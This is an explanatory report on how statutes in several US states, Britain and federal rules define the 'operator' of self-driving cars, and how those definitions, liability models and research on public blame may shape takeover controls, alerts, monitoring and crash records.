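# How legal definitions of "operator" shape the design of control interfaces in self-driving cars, drones and AI agents

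## What does a law do when it names an operator?

In laws on automated machines, the operator is the person, company or system that the law treats as running the machine. Drafters of older traffic codes hardly had to define the word, because one person at the wheel steered, watched the road, received any ticket and usually got sued after a crash. Automation separates these roles. American states began to define the operator of a self-driving car in 2011, and aviation authorities have had to do the same for drones. Legislators now have to do so for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction. Engineers must also build a control interface, which is the means by which a person starts, watches, corrects or stops an automated system, along with the records the system keeps. The interface's design may depend on whom the law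 expects to use it.

A car owner at home taps a button on her phone to send her empty car across town to collect a friend. On the way, it runs a red light and hits a moped rider. Several people will ask who was operating the car, each for a different reason. A police officer needs to know whom to fine, a licensing office who should have held a licence, and a safety regulator who should have been watching. The moped rider's lawyer is looking for somebody who can pay, and a prosecutor for somebody to charge. Legislatures can and do answer these questions separately.

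### Fines, licences and the duty to watch

North Carolina and Texas have different rules for who is fined when a self-driving car runs a red light. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Regulation of fully autonomous vehicles* makes the registered owner responsible for moving violations. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, defines the operator as the automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that does the driving. The citation, however, goes to the owner, or to the company holding a state authorization if the car runs under one. Naming the system as the operator makes the traffic rules apply to its driving, but the system can't pay a fine, so the law needs a separate clause to assign the ticket to a person or company.

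California divides responsibility differently. Its statute, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage", which here is the woman with the phone. But an officer who sees the car run the light can write a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which is a report to the manufacturer rather than a fine. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving dangerous. Before the procedure began in July 2026, driverless cars in California had broken traffic rules without consequences, according to *New Calif. Law Gives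 Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

Parking tickets avoid this difficulty because a city can charge them to a vehicle without finding out who drove it. The robotaxi company Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, which cost it $957,008, according to San Francisco figures relayed in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). Legislators can also avoid the question of who drove by penalizing the company directly. California now does this when a robotaxi blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). These rules are still a patchwork, and DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, found that police and states were still working out how to punish the companies.

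An offence normally needs an offender, so British drafters created the "traffic infraction" for self-driving vehicles. According to the official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), a vehicle commits one when it does anything that would be an offence, or would bring a penalty charge, if an individual had done it. The consequences fall on the authorised self-driving entity, so the law doesn't have to treat the owner as the driver. PACTS (2024), a British transport safety council, describes this entity as the one responsible for vehicles in automated mode.

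Whether anyone needs a driving licence is a separate question. North Carolina and Texas require none while a fully automated car drives itself. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a model statute for American states, requires none for a trip that the car completes by itself from departure to arrival. A car that can drive itself only on freeways still needs a licensed driver, because stopping on the shoulder does not complete the trip, but a car that pulls over in an unforeseen blizzard does not need one for that reason alone. States with the same licence rule can also set different insurance requirements. According to the state-by-state table in *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, Arizona and Oklahoma both require no licensed driver for highly automated cars, but Arizona requires the same liability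 cover as for any other car and Oklahoma requires at least $1 million.

The duty to watch can fall on someone the statute does not define as the operator. AB 1777 requires a manufacturer that runs cars in California with nobody aboard to monitor them continuously and to staff an emergency line, which a "remote human operator" must answer within 30 seconds. The statute does not define this person, who is separate from the operator who engages the technology. Only the remote operator has to know what the cars are doing. It is less clear whether the phone duty would cover a private car sent out by its owner, since the duty applies to a manufacturer that is itself "operating" the vehicle under a permit.

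Paying fines, holding a licence, monitoring and reporting are all regulatory duties. The state sets them as conditions for using the car on public roads, and police or an agency enforce them with tickets or by suspending a permit. They apply whether or not the car hurts anyone.

### Paying the injured, and prosecution

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. The injured person brings the claim, usually by showing that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. A traffic code can name an operator without changing civil liability. Under the model act, a company declares itself to the state as the "automated-driving provider" and becomes the car's only legal driver and operator while the system drives. The drafters comment that the provider should get the speeding ticket. But a clause in the act preserves remedies under other law, so the moped rider could still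 sue the owner for neglecting the brakes or the maker of a faulty sensor, as well as the provider.

Legislatures have a practical reason for this restraint. A traffic code consists largely of duties addressed to a driver or operator, so when no human is driving, a definition is needed to establish who must meet them. Injury law has no such gap, because courts can already hear claims against careless owners and the makers of defective products. A legislature that changed those claims would have to take sides between carmakers, insurers and victims. Texas lawmakers once limited the definition itself, making the owner of the driving system the operator "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic law. In 2025 they replaced that wording with text that makes the system itself the operator, "including" for that purpose, which leaves open what else it might be the operator for. Even where a law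 keeps traffic duties separate from injury claims, a traffic violation may still matter in a civil case, because many American courts can treat it as evidence of carelessness.

Britain's Parliament addressed compensation first. Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, *Automated vehicles*, makes the insurer liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. If the car has no insurance, the owner pays, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains. An insurer that has paid may then claim against anyone else at fault, including under product liability law. The moped rider does not have to work out who was operating anything, though the insurer and the manufacturer still argue over it. Parliament took another six years to settle who answers to the state for the driving.

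Criminal liability means punishment by the state after a prosecution, and for serious offences it generally requires a blameworthy act or state of mind. An owner who is making lunch while her car runs a red light is unlikely to meet that standard. According to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), British drivers are immune from criminal liability for how the vehicle drives while its automated features are engaged, and the self-driving entity faces civil sanctions instead. Texas law does contain a crime, but it 
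applies to running a commercial service without a human driver and without state authorization, not to the traffic violation. The offence is a misdemeanor, and each day counts separately. In that provision a person "operates" the vehicle, although one section earlier the operator is the software. The model act had already criticized states for using such words inconsistently, even within a single code.

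### Driver, owner, manufacturer, deployer

The meaning of "operator", then, depends on which law uses the word and for what purpose. The meanings of related terms vary too, but somewhat less.

A driver is ordinarily the human who performs the driving. California's 2026 regulations, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, stay close to this by defining the driver as the natural person in actual physical control when the car is *not* in autonomous mode. A car that is driving itself therefore has no driver in California, whereas under the model act its driver is a company. The owner holds title to the car and normally registers it, but need not have driven or operated it in any sense. In California, "manufacturer" includes a firm that fits autonomous technology to a car somebody else built, so a robotaxi company can be the manufacturer of its fleet.

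In European Union AI law, a deployer is, roughly, the party that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. The provider develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. For self-driving cars, the closest equivalent to a deployer is the company that runs a fleet, such as the holder of a Texas authorization. With robotaxis, one company often fills both roles, so the distinction is easy to miss.

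The California regulations also define a passenger as someone who may summon a vehicle or enter a destination but does not engage the technology. A robotaxi customer and the owner in the example might therefore tap buttons that look identical but have different legal effects. If the tap only summons the car, the customer remains a passenger, but if it engages the driving system while the driver's seat is empty, the person who tapped is the operator.

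### The driving task and the SAE levels

Legislators borrow much of their technical vocabulary from SAE International, an engineering standards body. California and Texas both write SAE's levels of automation into their definitions, although SAE offers the levels as technical descriptions, not legal rules.

The central concept is the dynamic driving task, called the driving task here, which is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. By this definition, the owner at home did none of the driving, though California's statute would make her the operator.

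SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts cars' features into six levels according to who performs the driving task. At Level 0 the human does all of it. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the human keeps watching the road while the feature helps with either steering or speed (Level 1) or both (Level 2). From Level 3 upward the system performs the whole task while engaged. The most important line for the law is therefore between Levels 2 and 3, which the guide *Driving Automation Definitions* explains this way: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The levels describe the role for which engineers designed the system, not what the person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road under cruise control is a negligent driver, not a passenger. A level also applies only to the feature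 in use, so if a car offers Level 2 in town and Level 3 on the motorway, the legal role of the person in the driver's seat changes when the car switches between them.

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain: the roads, weather, hours and other conditions it was designed for. Above Level 2, the question is who handles the fallback, the response when something fails or the car is about to leave that domain. At Level 3, conditional automation, a human does. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which reproduces SAE's table of roles, calls this person the "fallback-ready user", someone who need not watch the road but has to respond in time when the system issues a request. At Level 4, the system must handle the fallback itself. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, describes the system bringing the vehicle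 to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot safely continue. The model act's drafters deliberately left the term open; the usual example is a car on the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, but circumstances may demand more or less. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive. An empty car with nobody standing by to take over must be at Level 4 or 5.

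### The parts of a control interface

Five parts of the interface recur in these laws. The simplest is the control that engages and disengages the system. California's AB 1777, in the copy kept by AGORA, requires one "easily accessible to the operator" and a cabin light that shows when the technology is engaged. The operator must also be able to take over in several ways, including through the brake, the accelerator and the steering wheel. In Britain, the government must specify how a feature is engaged and disengaged when it authorises the feature, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Californian requirements suit an empty car poorly, because its operator may be miles away and unable to see a cabin light or press a brake pedal.

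A takeover request is the system's signal for a person to resume driving. North Carolina's statute, on Counsel Stack's *Applicability to vehicles other than fully autonomous vehicles*, calls it a "request to intervene" and defines it as a notification that the human should promptly begin or resume some or all of the driving. In British law, the equivalent is a "transition demand", which PACTS says gives the person a set period to assume control. California's statute requires the car to be able to come to a complete stop if the person does not respond.

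Driver monitoring uses sensors and software to check whether the responsible human is attentive or available, since a request is useless if the person is asleep. AB 1777's list of required equipment does not include driver monitoring, but it does include an event record. A separate mechanism must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision in read-only form, and the data must be kept for three years.

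A remote console lets someone elsewhere monitor the car and help it. California's DMV distinguishes two kinds of user. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, for instance when it cannot find a way past a blocked lane, but leaves the driving to the system. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Companies seeking to run cars without anyone aboard must describe what data the remote assistant receives, such as camera feeds and vehicle speed, and state the average and maximum delay on the connection.

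## Why would a definition of "operator" change the design of a control interface?

A developer pays for every part of a control interface, from the camera that watches the driver to the staff at the remote console. Statutes require some of these parts, and the developer decides whether the rest are worth the money. The legal definition of "operator" can affect that decision by changing how much of the cost of a crash the developer bears, which permits a design needs, and what each side has to prove after a crash. What each side has to prove then affects what the developer wants the car to record.

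### The developer's share of the losses

Suppose a developer is considering a better driver-monitoring camera. Let p0 be the yearly risk that a car crashes without the camera, p1 the risk with it, L the loss from a crash and c the yearly cost of the camera per car. The developer bears only a share of the losses, s, which runs from 0 to 1. A developer who looks only at money adds the camera when

s × (p0 − p1) × L > c

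Suppose a car's yearly risk of a crash is 1.0 in 10,000 without the camera and 0.6 in 10,000 with it, a crash costs $1,000,000, and the camera costs $25 a year. The camera then prevents $40 of losses per car per year, so it is worth having for society. But the developer adds it only if s, its share of the losses, is above 25/40, or 0.625. If the person in the driver's seat is the operator and the developer's share is 0.5, the camera saves the developer only $20, so the developer leaves it out. If the company becomes the operator and its share rises to 0.8, the saving is $32 and the developer adds the camera. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 would shift a lot of the losses to the developer but wouldn't change the design, because both shares are below 0.625.

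The model leaves out the buyer, who may bear some of the remaining losses. A buyer who understood what the camera did might pay extra for it, and the developer would then install it even if its own share of the losses, s, were low. A low s therefore does the most harm when buyers can't judge how safe a car is, or when the losses fall on strangers such as the moped rider.

### Permits and records

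Permits change the calculation more abruptly. Suppose the feature is now the ability to stop safely when the driver does not respond, with the same invented risks and cost, but it puts the car in a legal category that needs a permit costing another $30 per car per year. The feature now costs $55 and prevents $40 of losses, so the developer leaves it out even if it would bear all of those losses. A permit can also require something a company would otherwise leave out. A company that wants to run empty cars in California has to staff an emergency line, even if the line costs more than it saves.

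A record can be worth buying even if it prevents no crashes. The developer gains if the expected fall in its share of the loss, s, multiplied by p × L, exceeds the cost of the record. In the first example, the expected loss without the camera is $100 per car per year. If the developer expects to bear 0.7 of that, and a $5 log of the driver's hands and the car's warnings would lower its share to 0.5, the log would cut its expected loss by $20.

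The log also weakens the developer's reason to buy the camera. At a share of 0.7, the camera saved the developer $28 and cost $25. With the log, the share falls to 0.5 and the camera saves only $20, so the developer has a reason to drop it. Crash risk would then go back up, though drivers who know that the car is recording them may take more care. A log can also raise the developer's share, for instance if it shows that a takeover request came too late. But the developer chooses which signals to store before any crash, and can choose ones that help its own defence.

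### Two economic models

Economists have worked out fuller versions of this problem. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, modelled accidents with three parties: a manufacturer, a victim and a human operator who has at least some control over the robot. That control may amount to little more than maintaining the machine and heeding its warnings. They write the expected loss as

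(w × z / r) × p(x, y) × L

Here w and z are the operator's and the victim's activity levels, x and y are their levels of care, and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. Because r divides the whole expression, doubling research spending halves the expected loss. It also halves how much any extra human care reduces that loss, which reflects the assumption that automation replaces human care.

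Guerra and colleagues propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim goes uncompensated. If both were careless, the loss can be divided in several ways. If neither was, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. Under this rule, operators and victims have reason to be careful, and the manufacturer spends on research until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Careful operators still use the robot too much, because they never pay for its accidents. The manufacturer can correct this by recording usage and charging for it, for example by the mile.

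The rule gives manufacturers a second reason to keep records, because a manufacturer that can prove the operator was careless does not have to pay. Guerra and colleagues therefore expect manufacturers to install black boxes or dash-cams in cars and decision logs in surgical robots. They consider this an improvement because manufacturers can document an operator's carelessness far more easily than victims can, and because operators who expect to be caught will be more careful.

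That conclusion depends on operators being able to meet the standard of care. In the paper's equations, the manufacturer bears full liability when everyone is careful and none when the operator is careless. If the standard is to watch an automated car for hours without a lapse, many crashes will involve a careless operator, and the manufacturer will have little reason to prevent them. The paper counts ignoring the robot's alerts as careless, so a manufacturer could reduce its liability by adding alerts that people are likely to miss. The paper acknowledges that no legal system uses the rule and that its predictions are theoretical. Parisi has since extended residual liability to other third parties, and again considers their incentive to monitor how careful everyone else is.

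*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) models accidents without a human operator. Every car drives itself, every accident involves two cars, and each side loses $25,000. In one example, an owner could avoid 0.025 accidents a year by spending another $1,000 on safety. That would prevent $1,250 of harm, but only $625 of it would be the owner's own (s = 0.5 in the simple model), so the owner doesn't spend the money.

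In Shavell's model, making the manufacturer pay for all the harm its cars do to others does not solve this. The manufacturer recovers its payments through a mileage fee, so the owner pays $25,000 per accident in fees, while the other car's manufacturer compensates the owner for the damage to the owner's own car. The owner therefore loses $25,000, the same as with no liability. Shavell's remedy is to have the damages paid to the state, which leaves each owner facing the full $50,000.

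If this is right, moving liability from one party to another may have no effect on design, because the cost can return to the first party through prices. But the result relies on strong assumptions: both parties to the crash own such cars and suffer equal losses, the market is competitive, and buyers know how safe each car is. A pedestrian has no manufacturer that could charge them a fee or pay them compensation. When the victim is a pedestrian, a liable manufacturer passes on to the car's owner a cost the owner would otherwise escape, so it matters which party is liable. Guerra and colleagues also reject the assumption about buyers, since many of a robot's weaknesses appear only in use.

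### Who gets the blame

Both models assume that liability falls where the rule puts it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that blame reliably follows the rule. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error, although the operators had acted on false information from the control room's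 instruments.

The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when the right response was to lower it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so lowering the nose set the warning off again. News coverage focused on the pilots.

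Aviation law bears directly on this second case. A US federal rule makes the pilot in command responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Elish argues that if the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

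Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. Newspapers and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its maker. Elish points out that the technician had no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had spent months on it before the public heard. This implies that a warning on an interface, while it helps an operator to act, also gives investigators a reason to blame an operator who misses it.

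Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The cases show that operators were blamed, but not that designers planned it. Intent is hard to infer from a design. Under a 2015 Tesla proposal, for example, the driver would have approved each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. This would have added a human check and also made the lane change the driver's decision, so the control would look the same whichever purpose Tesla had in mind.

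Awad and Levine (2020) and their colleagues measured blame by experiment. In five studies, they gave almost 5,000 people in the United States stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one of them made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, human or not. When both did, they blamed the person more. The preprint, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives these averages from the second study, on a scale from 0 to 100, for stories in which nobody swerved to avoid the pedestrian:

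| Who was driving | Blame on the person | Blame on the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Person, with the car as backup | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Car, with a person as backup | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Car alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

If a jury divided the damages in proportion to these ratings, the maker's share would be about 0.70 for the car that drives alone and 0.46 for the car with a human backup. The invented camera, with its threshold of 0.625, would be worth adding to the first car but not the second. Real juries are less mechanical because they hear evidence and instructions, and the researchers warn that reactions to real crashes will also depend on emotional detail and on what commentators say.

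The bias against humans was also much smaller in the best sample, 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population, who read a realistic news story. They gave the person only about 2.6 points more blame than the machine, compared with about 17 points in each of the first two studies. Even an equal split gives the maker a share of 0.5, so most of the fall in its share comes from having somebody else to blame. The researchers nevertheless expect juries to favour carmakers when both drivers err. Iyad Rahwan, one of the team, repeats the point in *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that suggests regulation as a remedy.

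Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied whether people make allowances for a driver who could not react in time, in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Each of 250 participants read one of five stories in which a driver fails to take over after a sudden request from the car. Participants recognized that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but they did not shift responsibility to the car or the manufacturer, even when the driver's mind had merely wandered. Every story included an immediate takeover request, so the experiment did not test whether an earlier warning would have changed the blame.

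Blame could also lead manufacturers to build backup systems that are less likely to intervene. In the second study by Awad and colleagues, a machine that wrongly overrode a human driver scored 78 for blame, against 49 for one that failed to step in when it should have. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) raises the possibility that manufacturers will make such systems more passive to avoid crashes caused by wrongly overriding the driver. This is a prediction, as the experiments did not test how manufacturers design systems.

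### Other influences on the developer's share

The main objection to this reasoning is that the definition of the operator is only one influence on interface design, and perhaps a weak one. Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective car, whoever the operator was. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) draws on earlier vehicle lawsuits and concludes that manufacturers of self-driving cars are right to worry about what juries will do. This conflicts less with the blame experiments than it seems to, because the paper is concerned with cars that can operate without a human driver, where there may be nobody else to blame.

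Insurance and contracts also change who bears the losses. In Britain the insurer pays the victim first, so the manufacturer's share depends on what the insurer can later recover from it. Carmakers' terms of use require drivers to stay alert and ready to take over, and Beckers and colleagues note that this assigns liability to the driver. Such terms cannot bind a pedestrian who never agreed to them, but they may help the company argue that the driver was at fault.

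Reputation may matter more than any of these. If each crash also cost the developer in the invented camera example $700,000 in lost business, preventing crashes would be worth another $28 a year to the developer. That alone exceeds the camera's $25 cost, so the developer would install it even if s were zero.

A definition therefore affects design through s, the developer's share of the losses, only when these other influences leave the developer close to choosing a different design. The definition also has to affect who pays, and many traffic codes don't affect injury claims. The objection is weaker for permits, because a company without the required permit can't lawfully run its cars, however small its share of the losses.

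### What would count as evidence

So far this shows how a definition could influence an interface. Showing that one did starts with the order of events. If a company was already selling a feature before any legislature had proposed the definition, the definition did not produce it. If the feature came later, the order is less conclusive. Companies follow bills for years and may redesign a product before a vote, and drafters often write existing technology into law, in which case the design influenced the definition. Timing is stronger evidence when a feature appears soon after a law passes and similar products not covered by the law do not change.

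Developers' own explanations, found in permit applications, comments on draft rules, testimony and internal documents released in lawsuits, can help settle which way the influence ran. Their reliability depends on when and why they were given. A company fighting a proposed rule has a motive to exaggerate its effect on design, while a company defending itself after a crash, as Uber had to after a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, would rather talk about safety than liability. An engineer's memo from before any dispute is better evidence than either, but it may still be incomplete. A camera, for example, can serve both safety and the company's legal defence, and the engineer may mention only one.

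Comparing jurisdictions is the closest thing to an experiment. California and Texas define the operator differently, so if a car had one takeover procedure in California and another in Texas, that would suggest the law caused the difference, unless roads, customers or other rules explained it. A car that is the same everywhere is harder to interpret. The definitions may have had no effect, or the company may have built a single version to satisfy the strictest state. Local differences are more likely in warning times and data retention, which are software settings, than in steering wheels and cameras, which are expensive to vary from state to state.

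## Whom did the early self-driving car laws make the operator?

Nevada passed the first American law allowing self-driving cars on public roads in June 2011. The legislature left the details to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had to decide who would be responsible for a car that nobody was steering. The department's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012), in force from March 2012, defines the operator as whoever causes the car to engage, even from outside it. Another clause treats the operator as the driver for the purpose of enforcing traffic law. Operators needed an endorsement on their driving licence, and had to acknowledge on the application that the traffic laws applied to them at all times.

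This choice let the department keep the rest of the traffic code. Police could still ticket a licensed person, and nobody had to ask whether software can break a law. It also allowed for empty cars. The department hoped for driverless taxis, cars that people with disqualifying medical conditions could own, and engineering jobs in Nevada. Google, carmakers and insurers sent written comments. The objections that the department summarized were about which cars the rules covered, how testing would work, what the cars had to record and who would be liable for converted vehicles, and none were about the definition of the operator.

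The rules were stricter for testing than for private use. A test car had to carry two trained people who both monitored it, one of them in a position to take over the steering, throttle and brakes. In 2013 the legislature required a human operator in both test and private cars to monitor the car and sit where they could take immediate manual control. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) shows that wording struck out. So for about four years, Nevada's definition of an operator covered someone absent from the car, even though a statute seemed to rule that out.

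### Nevada's switch and alert

Before a dealer could sell a self-driving car in Nevada, its manufacturer or a licensed certification facility had to certify the controls. The car needed a switch to engage and disengage the self-driving system, and the switch had to be easy for the operator to reach and unlikely to distract them from the road. A light inside the car had to show when the system was driving. If the system detected a failure in its own technology, it had to alert the operator safely and require them to take control. If the operator could not take control or was not aboard, the car had to move out of traffic and stop.

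Cars that needed their operator aboard also had to let the operator take over in several ways, including through the brake, the accelerator and the steering wheel, and had to alert the operator that automated mode had ended. The certificate covered a crash-data recorder and an owner's manual explaining what the car could not do as well.

A rule that keeps a human as operator needs both the switch and the alert. The regulation excluded driver assistance and covered only cars that can drive without continuous human monitoring, so the operator might be reading when a sensor fails. She would need the alert to know that she had to act, and might be unable to act without a switch within reach. The switch also has a legal function, because a person becomes the operator by engaging the car's self-driving mode.

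Even together, they don't give the operator control over everything she answers for. The car alerts her only to failures that its system detects. If it mistakes a red light for a green one, it detects no failure and gives no alert, but the operator still gets the ticket. The regulation also covers an operator who is absent or unable to take control after an alert, but not one who is awake and ignores it. And because it lists a takeover and a stop as alternatives, a manufacturer could argue that a car sold only for use with its operator aboard doesn't need to be able to stop by itself.

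The regulation probably didn't produce the switch. To get a testing licence, a company had to prove that its cars had already driven at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode, which they could hardly have done without a way to turn the system on and off. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2012) cites a *New York Times* report from October 2010, eight months before Nevada's law, about Google cars driving themselves in traffic. The regulation could more plausibly have influenced what the car does when nobody takes over. An empty car must be able to pull out of traffic and stop, an ability that a test car with two trained people inside can do without.

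### Florida and California

Florida adopted almost the same definition a few weeks after Nevada's regulation took effect. The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to vehicles with autonomous technology* (2012) defines the operator as the person who engages the system, whether or not that person is in the vehicle, and requires only an ordinary driving licence. The legislature said it wanted to encourage safe development, testing and operation, and the House passed the bill 112 to 0.

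Florida also required an accessible way to engage and disengage the system, an indicator inside the car and an alert telling the operator to take control after a failure. An operator at home could therefore receive an alert she had no way to obey, and the law did not require the car to stop if nobody responded. The drafters seem to have widened the definition to include absent operators but written the equipment list for someone at the wheel.

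California's governor signed the state's law at Google's headquarters in September 2012, according to a photo caption in Fortune (2016). The setting suggests that Google welcomed the law, but not that it wrote the definition. Under the California Vehicle Code's *Section 38750* (2019), whoever is in the driver's seat takes priority as operator over the person who engages the system. If a passenger in the back starts the system while a friend sits behind the wheel, the passenger is the operator under Nevada's 2012 rule, whereas California's law gives that role to the friend, who can reach the pedals.

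California's equipment list resembles Nevada's, but its rule on what happens after an alert covers an operator who does not take control as well as one who can't. It also requires only a complete stop, so the statute itself allows the car to stop in its lane. The statute required a driver to sit in the driver's seat and monitor the car during tests, and it let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles require one for later use as well.

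### The federal letter to Google

States decide who may drive and who gets ticketed, while the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for how manufacturers build cars. Those standards define a driver as the occupant sitting directly behind the steering control. By 2015 Google was developing a car with no steering wheel or pedals, so no occupant could fit the definition. Google argued that controls would make the car less safe because occupants might use them to override the system's decisions. Chris Urmson, who ran the project, also wrote that automated systems react faster than human drivers and don't get distracted, as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Google says U.S. guidance crucial to development of self-driving cars*.

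Google asked NHTSA to treat the word "driver" as meaningless for a car that no occupant can drive, or else to read it as the driving system. For some rules, Google proposed treating the left front seat as the driver's position. In its reply, *Interpretation ID* (2016), NHTSA accepted the system as the driver. It reasoned that for such a car it makes more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

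This left several conflicts with federal safety standards unresolved. The brake standard requires a foot control, and NHTSA held that it could not waive that requirement through interpretation and would have to amend the rule. The standard on controls and displays requires the driver to be able to operate the controls and see the warning lights. The agency agreed that the system could be this driver, but it had no test for whether something is "visible" to software, so it could not conclude that the car complied. The lighting standard requires a manual way to cancel the turn signal and a headlamp switch that works by hand or foot. NHTSA did confirm to Google that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel, and it invited the company to apply for exemptions from the unresolved requirements.

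In this case the design came before the definition, since Google had already decided to leave out the controls and wanted a reading of "driver" that would fit. The new reading removed one obstacle, but the design still conflicted with rules that named particular controls, such as the brake pedal.

### From the person to the system

State legislators began to move in the same direction. By 2023, 18 states did not require an operator in the vehicle for at least some levels of automation, and eight required one, according to insurance-institute figures in slides from the University of Alabama's Transportation Policy Research Center (2023).

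Michigan changed its law in December 2016 and repealed an earlier prohibition on operating automated vehicles, according to the notes to the *Automated vehicles* division of the state code. Under the Michigan Compiled Laws (2020), a system that can work without a human operator counts as the driver or operator when the state assesses compliance with traffic law. The system also satisfies "electronically" any physical act the law requires of a driver. *Michigan's New Automated Vehicle Legislation*, by the law firm Miller Canfield, compares this to the federal letter but describes it as much broader. NHTSA's letter answered a question about building one kind of car, while Michigan's law applies the same idea to driving.

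But Michigan's legislators left in place an older definition, under which a person who operates an automated vehicle is an operator. A guest opinion in Legal News, *Michigan has work to do to makes its auto laws*, calls the two rules a complete contradiction. An analysis of the bills on Robohub, a robotics website, more cautiously says they complicate the existing concepts. Robohub's view seems fairer, because the newer rule covers only traffic compliance and the older one could still matter elsewhere. A separate provision of the Michigan Compiled Laws, on carmakers' on-demand fleets, lets remote assistance count as the driver and requires the manufacturer to insure the cars.

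Nevada's legislature rewrote its law in 2017 through a committee bill introduced for the governor's economic development office. For cars at SAE Level 3, the driver is still the person who engages the system. For a "fully autonomous" car (Level 4 or 5), *"Driver" defined* in the Nevada Revised Statutes excludes any natural person who engages the system, unless that person owns the car. A robotaxi customer therefore can't be ticketed as the driver, but a private owner who engages the system can. The legislature also dropped the duty to monitor and the special licence endorsement.

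The equipment rules changed at the same time. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Chapter 482A* (2025) requires the accessible switch, the indicator and the alert only in cars that are not fully autonomous. A fully autonomous car must instead be able to reach a minimal risk condition. So the owner who sends out an empty car is its legal driver, but the law no longer guarantees her a switch or an alert. The 2012 rules had given the controls to whoever held the legal role, but after 2017 the requirement depended on the car's level of automation.

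Florida's law, in the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), now makes the automated system the operator when it is engaged. But cars that are not fully autonomous may still need a person when they fail, so the equipment rule on LegalFix, a legal website, still provides for an alert. After the alert, a licensed human must take over or the car must reach a minimal risk condition.

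Under the Tennessee Code's *Liability for accidents involving an ADS-operated vehicle* (2018), the automated driving system is the driver or operator when it is fully engaged and someone is using it reasonably and according to the manufacturer's instructions and warnings. A dashboard warning can therefore affect who counts as the driver. The section does not specify who the driver is if the person ignores the warning, but the person at the controls is the obvious candidate.

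Texas first made the owner of the driving system the operator, in wording that the Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2024) preserves. It did not explain who that owner was, though a buyer may own the car and its sensors while the developer keeps the rights to the software. The 2025 rewrite avoids this problem by making the system itself the operator, including at Level 3. However, the clause that sends citations to the owner or authorization holder covers only Levels 4 and 5, so it does not specify who receives the ticket when a Level 3 car speeds.

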